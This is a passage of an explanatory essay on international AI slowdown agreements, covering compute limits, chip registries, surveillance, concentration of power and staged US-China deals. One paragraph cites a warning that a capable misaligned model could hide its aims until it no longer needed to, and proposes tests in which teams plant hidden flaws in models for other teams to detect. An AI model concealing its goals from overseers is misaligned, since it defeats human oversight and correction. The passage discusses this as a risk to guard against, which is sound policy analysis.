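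Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to do the development. A moderate slowdown could use a milder version of these rules:

| Change | Evidence needed | Who decides | If nobody decides |
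|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the limit | A serious incident, or capabilities rising faster than forecast | The chief inspector for 30 days, then both governments | The previous limit returns |
| Loosen it by one step | Safeguards that have worked on current models, and a way to monitor the next ones | Both governments, after independent assessors publish their advice | The limit stays |
| End it | A lasting regime is in place, or assessors agree that the danger has passed | Both governments, with a vote in Congress | The limit stays until its expiry date |

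The last column matters because either government can block a decision. If the limit lapsed whenever they failed to agree, either one could end the slowdown by doing nothing. Keeping the limit in place lets either government hold the other back, but only until the expiry date.

Companies should not judge whether their own safety research has succeeded, since they would profit from a looser limit. A period without accidents is weak evidence of success because, as Kokotajlo warns, a capable misaligned model could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. A better test would use the deliberately misaligned models that researchers create under Plan A. One team could give a model a hidden flaw, and the limit would loosen only if other teams could reliably find such flaws.

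Both Plan A and Plan S allow the restrictions to continue if safety research has not advanced, but Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why they cannot last forever. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous model. A secret project using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors had missed might start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

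A slowdown in the United States alone can last much less time, and the AI Futures Project would let companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. If a review finds little progress, governments should therefore keep the limit, move more compute to safety research and start negotiating a stricter regime while the temporary one still works.

### Powers that outlast their purpose

Governments may keep temporary powers after the reason for them has gone. The simplest safeguard is a fixed expiry date, so that legislators have to vote again to extend the powers. But a compute cap that expires automatically might end just as AI becomes most dangerous. One compromise is to set an early expiry date for the cap and a later one for the chip registry, because recording where chips are restricts people much less than limiting their use.

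Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and public reporting. Astral Codex Ten says that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A before the danger is much clearer, which in the scenario happens in 2028 or 2029. This answers the complaint that strict controls would be premature, but it is less reassuring about whether they would become permanent, because legislators often examine new powers least carefully in an emergency.

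### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some critics reject the comparison between AI chips and uranium. Governments can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips are general-purpose, so monitoring them may reveal what people use them for.

The best-known reply is Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It compares Plan A's rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The rules would not cover phones or laptops, and training one frontier model on those would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all the ones in the world. According to the essay, the price of AI chips would rise by perhaps a few per cent, and there would be other drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models (those that anyone can download)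 after 2030. Governments might also have to tax phones and computers if production were on course to double.

This is a convincing defence of a chip registry, but a less convincing one of monitoring what chips do. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, people could use most models, though not the most advanced, without anyone keeping a record. Data centres would log work in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Plan S is more intrusive towards AI researchers, because governments would have to check what they study. Scher and colleagues defend this partly as a way to avoid monitoring ordinary computers, which they consider morally undesirable. Those computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving.

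The power to shut down chips could be abused. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the work of any monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement is probably worse, since perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. Plan A aims to spread power by making companies publish their algorithms and giving other countries a share of the compute. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

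Astral Codex Ten is less confident, because a government could ban open-weight models without ever requiring companies to publish their algorithms. Lawmakers could guard against this by putting both measures in one law and making the ban depend on publication. Forethought worries instead that Plan A would bring China close to the United States in both compute and algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, China might win the race and a single dictator could rule the world.

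Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises against any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A registry is less likely to be misused than a licensing agency, which decides who may develop AI.

### Whether a weak agreement displaces a stronger one

A weak first agreement could also let politicians treat the problem as settled, as Trump's adviser David Sacks did after the White House Accord. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that its own favourite policy, risk assessments, could be run badly and crowd out rules that companies would find harder to game.

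MIRI nevertheless recommends starting small. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking its own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would then test inspection methods together while negotiating verifiable limits. Scher and colleagues say arms control agreements have historically developed in stages like these. Waiting for a complete agreement is also risky, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres in the meantime.

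The first agreement could set deadlines for the later steps. The two governments might have six months to start announcing large training runs and a year to hold a joint inspection trial. If China missed a deadline, the United States could suspend chip sales until China met it, and if the United States missed one, China could suspend its own reports.
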